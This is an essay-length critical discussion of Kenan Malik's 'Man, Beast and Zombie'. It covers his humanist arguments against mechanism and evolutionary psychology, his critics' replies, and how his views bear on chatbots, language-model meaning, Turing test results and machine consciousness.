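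Humans have plainly achieved more than chimpanzees, but "object" is a poor word for a chimpanzee. Malik's idea of a subject combines the ability to feel, to pursue a purpose, to act for a reason and to ask whether the reason is a good one. Only the last of these clearly sets humans apart, since a chimpanzee cracking a nut has a purpose and a dog with a broken leg feels pain.

Malik argues that reasons explain behaviour in a way that causes do not. Harris considers this one of his most compelling arguments. Suppose a juror votes to acquit. A neuroscientist might one day trace every event in her brain that led her to raise her hand. The juror would say that it was too dark for the witness to see the defendant's face, and another juror could answer that there was a street lamp. The neuroscientist's explanation can't be criticised in this way. Malik applies the same distinction to reason as a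 whole. Natural selection may explain why people find certain truths obvious but, as the philosopher Robert Nozick conceded, it doesn't independently justify trusting reason.

A reason can also be a cause. The juror might have a good reason to acquit and yet vote that way because she wants to go home. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone's real reason for acting must have caused the action. Malik seems to need this view, since he agrees with Dennett that the baseball player's desire not to be hit makes him turn his head. His contrast between reasons and causes makes most sense as one between two kinds of explanation rather than between free acts and caused ones.

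This fits his belief that free will is compatible with determinism. But in the same review of Dennett he adds that freedom develops through history, and that Stone Age people "could not be free in any real sense", since they had little control over nature. Here he confuses power over one's life with the ability to choose. A hunter who cannot cure an infection can still decide whether to share his meat, and his companions can blame him if he keeps it. In his 2002 review of Pinker and Gray, Malik also traces the modern sense of self to the age of Shakespeare, Rembrandt and Descartes. If people needed that sense of self to be subjects, most humans who have ever lived would have been objects. Malik's thesis would be easier to defend if he held that all humans are subjects and that history has changed how they see themselves and how much they can do.

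### Materialism without mechanism

Malik regards himself as a materialist, and in the New Humanist essay he separates three things the word can mean:

1. Physical matter is the only stuff that exists.
2. People can explain all events without appealing to the supernatural or the divine.
3. The explanations of natural science are enough for all phenomena, including mental and social ones.

He accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he calls mechanism. A banknote shows that this combination is coherent. It is made only of matter, and no spirit gives it value, yet a chemist who analysed it completely would not learn what it can buy. To learn that, she would have to find out what people and banks will accept.

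Malik compares scientists who insist on using only the tools of natural science to a drunk who drops his keys in the gutter but looks under a lamp-post because the light is better there. The comparison works only if what the scientists are looking for is beyond the reach of those tools. The banknote example supports this for money, but Malik still has to show the same for consciousness.

Malik makes his position sound stranger than it is with a phrase he used for two decades. Humans, he writes, are subject to biological and physical laws but can "design ways of breaking the constraints" of those laws. The phrase appears in Prospect's *Natural science* (2000), which he wrote shortly before the book came out, and again in *Why human agency matters* (2021), his essay for Engelsberg Ideas. Taken literally, it means that people can do what the laws of physics forbid, but Malik evidently means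 only that they can change the conditions in which the laws operate. An aeroplane's wings, for instance, produce enough lift to overcome its weight without suspending gravity. His own example in the Prospect essay is farming, which breaks no law of biology. Prince Charles had praised traditional agriculture for working "with the grain of nature", and Malik replied that all agriculture works against it, by transforming the landscape and breeding new varieties.

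In the 2002 review, Malik wrote accurately of breaking the constraints of "our biological and physical limitations", but he later went back to "laws". Overcoming such limitations does not by itself make humans exceptional, because a beaver also alters a river to suit its needs. Humans differ because they can choose new goals and reconsider old ones.

### The appeal to cultural pessimism

Malik also tries to explain why mechanism became popular. In *The Owl of Minerva Flies at Dusk*, his review for Literary Review, Bryan Appleyard quotes the book's claim that mechanism's triumph owes as much to "our culture's loss of nerve" as to scientific advance. After two world wars, the Holocaust, the gulags and environmental damage, many people concluded that whatever humans do to the world makes it worse. Malik thinks this made it easier to believe that humans are only beasts or machines. He cites the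 evolutionary biologist Rob Foley, who wrote that during the twentieth century apes came to seem more angelic and humans more apish. Malik blames the same pessimism for postmodernism. Postmodernists treat the human subject as a myth of European culture, while some mechanists treat it as an illusion produced by the brain.

His evidence consists mostly of remarks by other intellectuals, which show that the mood existed but not that it changed what scientists believed. There are also counterexamples. Lawson-Tancred points to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who published *L'Homme machine* in the middle of the Enlightenment, when intellectuals did not generally despair of reason. Pinker later wrote two long books defending human progress without giving up evolutionary psychology. Malik notes in the Prospect essay that the science writer Matt Ridley found support for free markets in human evolution,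 while the philosopher Peter Singer found support for a cooperative left. He thinks such writers look to natural selection because people have lost faith in politics, but it may equally be that evolutionary theory appeals to people with political hopes.

Malik's explanation of why mechanistic views became fashionable also varies in strength, and the moderate version is easier to believe. In the book, he gives culture as much weight as science. In the New Humanist essay, he says the views became fashionable "not because of advances in science", but in 2021 he again describes the causes as partly scientific and philosophical.

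Even if Malik were right about the pessimistic mood, mechanism could still be true. Anxiety may convince a man that he is ill, and he may still be ill. Malik himself separates what caused a belief from what justifies it. Pessimism might explain why people accepted weak evidence for mechanism, but someone first has to show that the evidence was weak. The claim about pessimism therefore depends on Malik's arguments against evolutionary psychology and the computer model and adds no support to them.

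### Does the thesis imply dualism?

Campbell thinks Malik's position leads to dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing. If evolution produced the human body but not human society, and consequently not the mind, then the mind seems to stand outside nature. Campbell knows that Malik does not want this conclusion. On the book's last page, Malik criticises Appleyard for opening the door to mysticism and says that mysticism and mechanism are "both irrational accounts of human nature". But Campbell expects some readers to cite the book as proof that science is irrelevant.

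Malik (2000), in *Hey scientist, we're special, so get used to it*, gave his best answer a week before the book came out. Descartes had divided the world into physical and mental stuff, and Malik thinks scientists are so afraid of the mental kind that they refuse to admit that anything non-physical exists. He proposes instead that a thing exists if it has causes or effects. Nato meets this test because it bombed Yugoslavia, yet it does not consist of its Brussels headquarters or the people inside. Malik says that it exists as relationships and not as a special kind of stuff, so nobody has to believe in "social atoms".

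This clears him of Descartes's dualism, but it leaves the question of how a relationship can move anything physical. Nerves and muscles moved the pilots' hands, and the hands released the bombs, which seems to leave nothing for Nato to do. Malik can answer that Nato was not an extra force. The pilots flew because of an order, and a description of their nerves alone would not explain why they were there. In the 2002 review he compares the claim that the self is simply a brain process to Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society, only individuals and families. Individuals do make up a society, but describing them does not fully describe the society.

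The comparison works better for institutions than for consciousness. Nato exists because governments agreed to it, but a headache exists without anyone's agreement. The argument also doesn't support Malik's claim that only humans create non-physical things by interacting. Rank in a baboon troop is a relationship too, and it affects which baboon eats first.

### Does it rule out scientific explanation?

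The philosopher Jeremy Stangroom replied to the New Humanist essay with *There is Something Wrong With Humanism*, published by Butterflies and Wheels. He accuses Malik of deciding in advance, for humanist reasons, that scientists cannot explain consciousness and agency mechanistically. He compares the danger of this to the case of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose false theory of heredity prevailed because it suited official ideology. Stangroom thinks Malik offers no argument and only repeats that people seem to have inner lives.

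Stangroom illustrates what humanists might fear with an experiment by Benjamin Libet. Volunteers waggled a finger at some point within 30 seconds and reported when they had become aware of intending to do it. An electrical change in the brain began 300 to 400 milliseconds before the moment they reported. Stangroom admits that the result is controversial and that Libet drew no radical conclusion from it. But he argues that agency might turn out to be an illusion, and that nobody is entitled to rule this out in advance.

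Libet's experiment is a poor test of agency in Malik's sense, because the volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. They had reasons for taking part, but they had acted on those before the experiment began. Still, Stangroom's general point does not depend on the experiment.

Malik had already partly answered this objection. In *Why a man is not just another animal*, a talk he gave in 2001, he says he is arguing only that a mechanistic science ignores human subjectivity, not that science cannot understand humans. In the New Humanist essay, he sees no obstacle to a "rational, scientific account of human subjectivity", as long as researchers do not rely solely on the methods of natural science. Malik does not ask anyone to reject an experimental result, so the comparison with Lysenko is unfair.

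But Stangroom is right on the central issue. Malik conceded in 2006 that there was not yet a conceptual framework for thinking about beings that are both subject and object. Without one, he cannot know how much of the eventual explanation will come from natural science. Stangroom's suspicion about Malik's motives does not help settle this, nor does Malik's suspicion about pessimism refute mechanism.

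### Reduction and the legacy of the Enlightenment

Lawson-Tancred accuses Malik of misunderstanding what happens when scientists reduce one theory to another. They state bridging laws, which connect the terms of the two theories. For example, physicists connected the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its moving molecules, and people went on talking about temperature. He argues that if scientists ever reduced morality, art and religion to physics, the bridging laws would preserve all the richness of the present explanations.

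Malik answers in the 2002 review that the claim that selves are brain processes is either trivial or untrue. It is trivial if it means that brain processes underlie all thought, which nobody denies, and untrue if it means that nothing else needs explaining. To explain why people turned against slavery, he points to the political ideas of the Enlightenment, the changing economic needs of capitalism and the struggles of the enslaved.

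Lawson-Tancred could accept all this and add that each of these events also has a physical description. He and Malik would then disagree about whether bridging laws for such things exist. Fodor gave a reason to doubt that they do in 1974. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a bank's records, so no single physical property corresponds to being money. This argument would be awkward for Malik to use, because the idea that different materials can do the same job also supports the computer model of mind.

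Lawson-Tancred also objects that evolutionary psychologists need not try to explain everything about people. Some do try, and Malik quotes Cosmides and Tooby, who call human minds, behaviour, artefacts and culture "all biological phenomena". But Malik's criticism does not apply to researchers with more modest aims.

Lawson-Tancred also calls Wilson, Dawkins, Dennett and Pinker the true heirs of the Enlightenment, because its philosophers too applied natural science to people and believed in a universal human nature. Malik describes the tradition differently, saying that humanists saw people as part of the natural order but thought that the ability to understand that order made them exceptional. Both views have precedents in the Enlightenment, but this doesn't show that either is right.

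### Choice, and the view from outside

Harris, a clinical psychologist who accepts the principles of evolutionary psychology, denies that it limits human agency "in any arena of life that matters". But he admits that he and others who accept those principles have not explained very well how an evolved mind can choose freely. Malik makes the same complaint about Dawkins, who wrote that humans alone can rebel against the tyranny of their genes. Malik says that Dawkins believes in conscious, rational agents in his everyday life, but that his science does not give him the resources to understand them (p. 356).

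Pinker's explanation, which Malik discusses in the 2002 review, is that the mind has many parts, and evolution has given people sympathy, foresight and self-respect as well as greed and malice. Malik objects that this makes values biological, when Pinker had said they were separate from nature. But Pinker does explain how someone can resist an impulse. A dieter refuses cake because she also wants to be healthy and can imagine the consequences of eating it. He does not explain why people in different centuries resist different impulses, and Malik is right to turn to history for that.

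Malik also argues, on page 383, that people who accept a scientific explanation of someone's mind as an excuse have chosen to see that person as an object. But he believes that freedom is compatible with determinism, so he must think people can be responsible for acts that have causes. An evolutionary cause is then no better an excuse than any other. Evolutionary psychologists can accept this, as Pinker does when he distinguishes explaining an act from excusing it.

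Rée likes Malik's proposal to supplement "objective causes" with "subjective reasons" but doubts that it will bring lasting peace between Darwinists and humanists. He thinks they differ in point of view more than in theory. Wilson wanted to study humans as a zoologist from another planet would. According to Rée, Malik adopts the same perspective and merely asks the visiting zoologists to consider history too. Neither can sustain this perspective, because both reason as historians when they write about their own subject. Rée prefers the view of the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who held that the proper name for the science of mind was "history".

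Malik would agree with much of this, since he regards agency as a product of history and politics as well as nature. But he also follows Thomas Nagel in thinking that people can step back from their own perspective, and then from that of their culture, to reach a more objective view. This is less true of people who are trying to decide something than of people who are trying to understand it. A woman deciding whether to leave her job has to weigh the reasons for and against. She can't settle the matter by predicting what she will do, however much she knows about people like her. An observer who adds her reasons to a list of causes still isn't in her position, so Rée's doubt about a single theory of subject and object is justified, although biologists and historians can still each offer partial explanations.

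### Verdicts and later versions

Tallis wrote the warmest review and found "not a duff sentence" in the book. He had attacked the same theories in several books of his own, and Malik quotes him as an ally, so his one reservation is more informative than his praise. He thought Malik was less comfortable with the philosophy of mind than with the biology of race, which fits the weaknesses in Malik's treatment of Fodor. The philosopher Mary Midgley called the book "a helpful and important book" in the London Evening Standard, as quoted on Malik's website. Paul Taylor, in the Skeptic, thought Malik had done "rather well" at the difficult job of condensing rival theories and setting them in their social context.

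Appleyard wanted the book cut by more than half and dismissed the first 300 pages as a flat prologue. He judged Malik's own view "simple and flawed", but truer than most of the ideas Malik attacks. Lawson-Tancred, by contrast, praised the survey but regretted its "perversely unsatisfactory conclusion".

Malik has not substantially changed his thesis since. In the 2003 review of Dennett he kept to the book's position on free will, and in a 2015 review of books by Julian Baggini and John Gray he still disagreed with intellectuals who call freedom an illusion.

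The 2021 essay repeats long passages from 2001 almost word for word, with a few qualifications. Malik now writes that humans possess, "or believe we possess", purpose and agency, a hedge he had introduced by 2006. He also calls himself a naturalist, in the older sense of someone who rejects supernatural explanations. His description of animals seems to change too. In 2000 he wrote that they lack "consciousness, foresight and will", but in 2021 he replaced "consciousness" with "self-consciousness", which leaves room for animals that feel without reflecting on themselves. Later in the 2021 essay, however, he withdraws this concession by writing that humans possess consciousness and agency "unlike any other beings".

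## The argument applied to chatbots and AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Malik wrote about AI well before chatbots became popular. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a column for the British newspaper the Observer, he discussed public fears of the technology. The headline described "techno panic" as a greater worry than robots. He returned to the subject in December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next.

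Malik opened the 2022 column with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, which he had asked for a sceptical opening in his own style. He found the prose stolid but the attempt impressive. He wrote that later versions would make fewer mistakes but still face a fundamental problem: computers handle symbols without regard to meaning, while humans get meaning from living among others. The column does not mention *Man, Beast and Zombie*. Its claim about computers is Searle's, and its claim about humans continues the book's argument that language, and therefore the mind, is public. Malik writes that he makes sense of himself only within "a community of other thinking, feeling, talking beings".

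Malik adapts the old argument in one respect. He says that a program may recognise statistical patterns instead of following rules for transforming symbols, but he treats the difference as unimportant. His critics can best challenge him on this point, because a language model finds its patterns in sentences that people wrote to mean something, whereas the letters in a logical rule about "P" and "Q" have no such history.

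### Human agency in the later columns

In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (2023), Malik tells the story of Randal Quran Reid, a young African American man whom police in Georgia arrested for thefts in New Orleans. Reid had never been to Louisiana, but police there had relied on a false match from facial recognition software, which their warrants described as "a credible source". He spent six days in jail. Malik blames the people who built the software, used it, believed it and ignored Reid's protests. He complains that people now see "the machine as the agent and humans as victims". He had objected in the book to scientists who describe subjects as objects, and here he objects to people who treat a machine as a subject and themselves as objects it acts on.

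He is right about Reid. A court can ask the officers why they didn't check whether Reid had ever been to Louisiana, and they, unlike the software, could be made to give a reason or admit they had none.

Malik is less convincing when he extends the argument to fears that AI could cause human extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (2023), he writes that tools rarely cause harm by themselves and that the real danger comes from the people who control them. But a machine that pursued a badly chosen goal could do great damage without being a subject, just as a flood can. The size of the danger depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can stop them.

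In the same column, Malik criticises "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. He rightly asks whose values these would be, since people disagree about free speech, privacy and much else. He adds that algorithms are biased against minorities precisely because they are aligned with human values, having learned from a world full of discrimination. This confuses what people do with what they think is right. A hiring program that copies past discrimination reproduces what people have done, while people who work on alignment could reasonably say they are aiming for what people think is right.

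*Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) adds a political explanation. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, an atomic war leads to a benevolent dictatorship, and King Egbert remarks that the governed will show their consent by silence. Malik calls the claim that a technology is too dangerous for democratic control and must be looked after by a select few the "Egbert manoeuvre". His example is OpenAI, whose then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written to Elon Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Malik also quotes Richard Dawkins, one of the main targets of *Man, Beast and Zombie*, who said after the Brexit referendum that it was unfair to ask "unqualified simpletons" to make such decisions. Malik again connects a low view of human beings with a loss of faith in politics.

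*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that the leaders of the three top AI companies have all said AI could lead to human extinction. Some of them may benefit from saying so, but a self-serving warning can still be true, just as mechanism could be true even if pessimism made it popular. Malik also dismissed the warning because he thought machines were nowhere near human intelligence. That was a judgement about the AI of 2023 and 2024, and it needs checking again as the systems improve.

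Malik's August 2025 essay, *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity*, approaches AI through the history of reading. It begins with a 1940 survey in which working-class children, most of whom would leave school at 14, had recently read *Jane Eyre* and *Gulliver's Travels*. Malik also describes a Nottinghamshire miner who became so absorbed in a poem by Oliver Goldsmith that he let tubs of coal crash. The miner was not reading to produce anything, so a machine that summarised the poem would have saved him no work. The Observer's headline for the essay was *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*. Malik had made a similar point in 2022, when he quoted the educator John Warner's view that ChatGPT's success with school essays is "mainly a comment on what we value".

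Malik does not appear to have published anything on AI in 2026. As of mid-November 2026, the newest post on his blog was from October 2025, although he may have written elsewhere. In July 2026, the economist Yanis Varoufakis made an argument similar to Malik's in *AI and the false consciousness trap*, saying that people who ascribe human traits to chatbots give power to the technology's owners.

### What performance can settle

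Anyone can check Malik's claims about what machines can do. In 2022 he reported that ChatGPT would say that nine women could produce a baby in one month, that a kilo of beef was heavier than a kilo of compressed air, and that eating crushed glass was healthy. He expected the next version to make fewer such mistakes, so he did not base his argument on them. But in 2023 and 2024 he kept writing that ChatGPT had "negligible understanding of the real world", and in June 2023 he called it "supremely good at cutting and pasting text".

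Recent results in mathematics do not fit that description. Rivka Galchen's New Yorker article *The Year Math Changed Forever* (2026) is about AI that solves problems that "stumped the field for decades". A machine cannot cut and paste a proof that nobody has written. The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the same mistake when he says that chatbots can only "regurgitate" what other people have written, a remark repeated in Quillette's *AI Is Not About To Become Sentient* (2026).

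The proofs also affect the book's case for human exceptionalism. Malik had pointed out that people investigate things their ancestors did not need to know, such as the structure of DNA. AI systems now contribute to such inquiries. To find a proof, a system must also separate valid steps from invalid ones, which resembles judging whether a reason is a good one. Malik can reply that mathematicians chose these problems and wanted the answers, whereas the machine would have worked the same way on an unrelated task. This distinction between reaching a goal and having one is fair, but it means he can no longer treat scientific achievement alone as the sign of a subject and has to rely on the desire to know.

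Lawson-Tancred's view that pattern recognition makes humans unique has fared worse. The software that misidentified Reid was also recognising patterns, though badly. By 2026 the same ability was being used as a reason to think less of machines, with Quillette describing language models as "vast pattern-recognisers" to deny that they have minds. People who stop treating pattern recognition as the mark of a mind once machines can do it were probably judging minds by something else.

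Chatbots have also passed Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. They told some of the models to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple scripted rules. The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

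| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the teenager | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing the teenager | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instructions | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person nearly three times out of four when it played a teenager. Turing predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. With minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met that threshold across all games, though not among the undergraduates alone. Even ELIZA came within seven percentage points of it, which suggests that the forecast set a low standard for intelligence.

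Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human.

None of this refutes Malik, who said in 2022 that ChatGPT could persuasively mimic human language. But half of the games included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, which he thinks come from a shared life. A machine can now talk about friendship well enough to fool a stranger for five minutes, though it has never had a friend. If Malik is right about the difference that living among others makes, that difference may not show in a short conversation.

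### Whether language models inherit meaning

Malik's own premises can be used against him on the question of what meaning consists in. If other people can fix what "DNA" refers to when a poorly informed speaker uses it, they might also fix what it refers to when a language model uses it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this argument from Putnam's examples, including the elm and the beech. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but do not refer to anyone. Luke, a student, texts the same sentence after reading it in a one-line article, which is all he has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano, because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man himself.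 A language model that learned from the same article also received words with a history, not just shapes, so its word "Peano" may refer to Peano too.

They do not claim to have proved that it does. For them, the question is whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers, and Malik can answer that it does not. Their example against that answer is Izzy, an imagined person who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept him as a fellow speaker. The example is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without having seen or touched them, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out.

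*Man, Beast and Zombie* has had little visible influence on debates about AI. Reviewers discussed it soon after publication, and Murphy returned to its theory of language in 2016. Mandelkern and Linzen do not mention Malik, and Jones and Bergen do not discuss the book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) do not discuss it either; the "Malik" in one example in their paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is an imaginary five-year-old.

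Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that reference depends on the outside world but argue that it also requires an intention. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal, she has said something false, even if everyone else can see that a cricket bat is stuck there. Borrowing a word also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, because they learn only which pieces of text tend to follow which. Readers supply the meaning, as they might with the ants' tracks.

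Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever bat the text is about. This is true when the word enters the model, but the model then adjusts its representation of each word based on the surrounding words. The physicist Rhee notes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) that models can distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set a modest standard for intentions. A speaker need not be able to state her intention, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". If researchers found a state inside a model that stood for the animal and caused the model to produce the word, the model would come close to meeting that standard. Rhee cites research that has found internal features corresponding to particular entities, but treats it only as indirect evidence for a derivative kind of reference,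 without human understanding.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. They conclude that meaning makes no difference to a model, because it would learn exactly the same thing from this community's texts as from English ones if the statistics were the same. But externalists say something similar about people. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there would have had the same thoughts and habits as people on Earth. Their word "water" would still have referred to a different liquid, but nobody infers from this that either word was meaningless.

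Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reject the externalist approach in a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Its title, as listed in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), includes the phrase "internalist rejoinder". Internalists hold that a word gets its meaning from concepts in the speaker's mind. Malik cannot use that defence without giving up his own theory.

Malik can instead appeal to embodiment. A model that has learned only from text has never tasted an apple. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models that also process images and other sensory data could connect their words to something outside language. This would satisfy a critic who requires only contact with things. Malik seems to require more than a camera when he writes "embodied and embedded in the world", perhaps a body that gets hungry and can come to harm. He does not explain why understanding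 the word "elm" would require such a body.

The social side of his argument is stronger. Besides exchanging sentences, members of a community make promises, accept blame and answer for what they say. Rhee agrees that language models do not take responsibility for their words. When a chatbot recommends crushed glass, people complain to the company. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports a related argument Cowley made in 2025, that a model's output persuades because it is familiar and that people add the meaning through their own use of language.

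Being answerable to others is plausibly a requirement for being an agent, but not for using a word to refer to something. A toddler who points and says "dog" refers to the dog long before anyone holds her to a promise, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of machines than of children. Malik could grant that a chatbot's words refer and still deny that the chatbot understands them or acts for reasons. That would fit his columns on responsibility, but he would have to give up his claim that meaning itself is beyond computers.

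Specialists disagree too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to study the models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments. Such research could show whether a model has the internal structure that a given theory of meaning requires, but it could not show which theory is right.

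### Whether AI systems could be conscious

Malik's columns say little about machine consciousness, although the book treats consciousness as central to being human. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that a language model he worked on was sentient, and Google fired him. Almost nobody took him seriously at the time, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn't Conscious* (2026). But the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has since said that AI already shows signs of sentience, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he cannot be sure that the company's chatbot Claude is not conscious. Ingram (2026) writes in *Is it bad that Anthropic doesn't know if Claude is conscious?* that this may sound hypothetical or deeply worrying, depending on how one feels about AI.

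The writer Ted Chiang takes the opposite side in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), an essay for the Atlantic. Anthropic had published an 84-page "constitution" for Claude, in which it described the chatbot's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Chiang suggests that the company's real strength is anthropomorphism.

Conversation is poor evidence for or against machine consciousness. A model that has learned from what people write about pain and loneliness will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. Commercial motives do not settle the question either. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* observes that companies have little reason to build a conscious machine, since most of their customers want a machine that works without breaks. But it also reports that some researchers think consciousness could arise as a side effect of improving a system's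 ability to plan and reason.

Malik is a materialist, so he would need a further reason to think that no machine could be conscious. His account of social meaning does not provide one, since it would apply equally well to zombies.

People can doubt that machines are conscious without accepting human exceptionalism. The American writer Michael Pollan denies that AI is conscious but thinks that plants might be, whereas Malik regards both AI and plants as objects.
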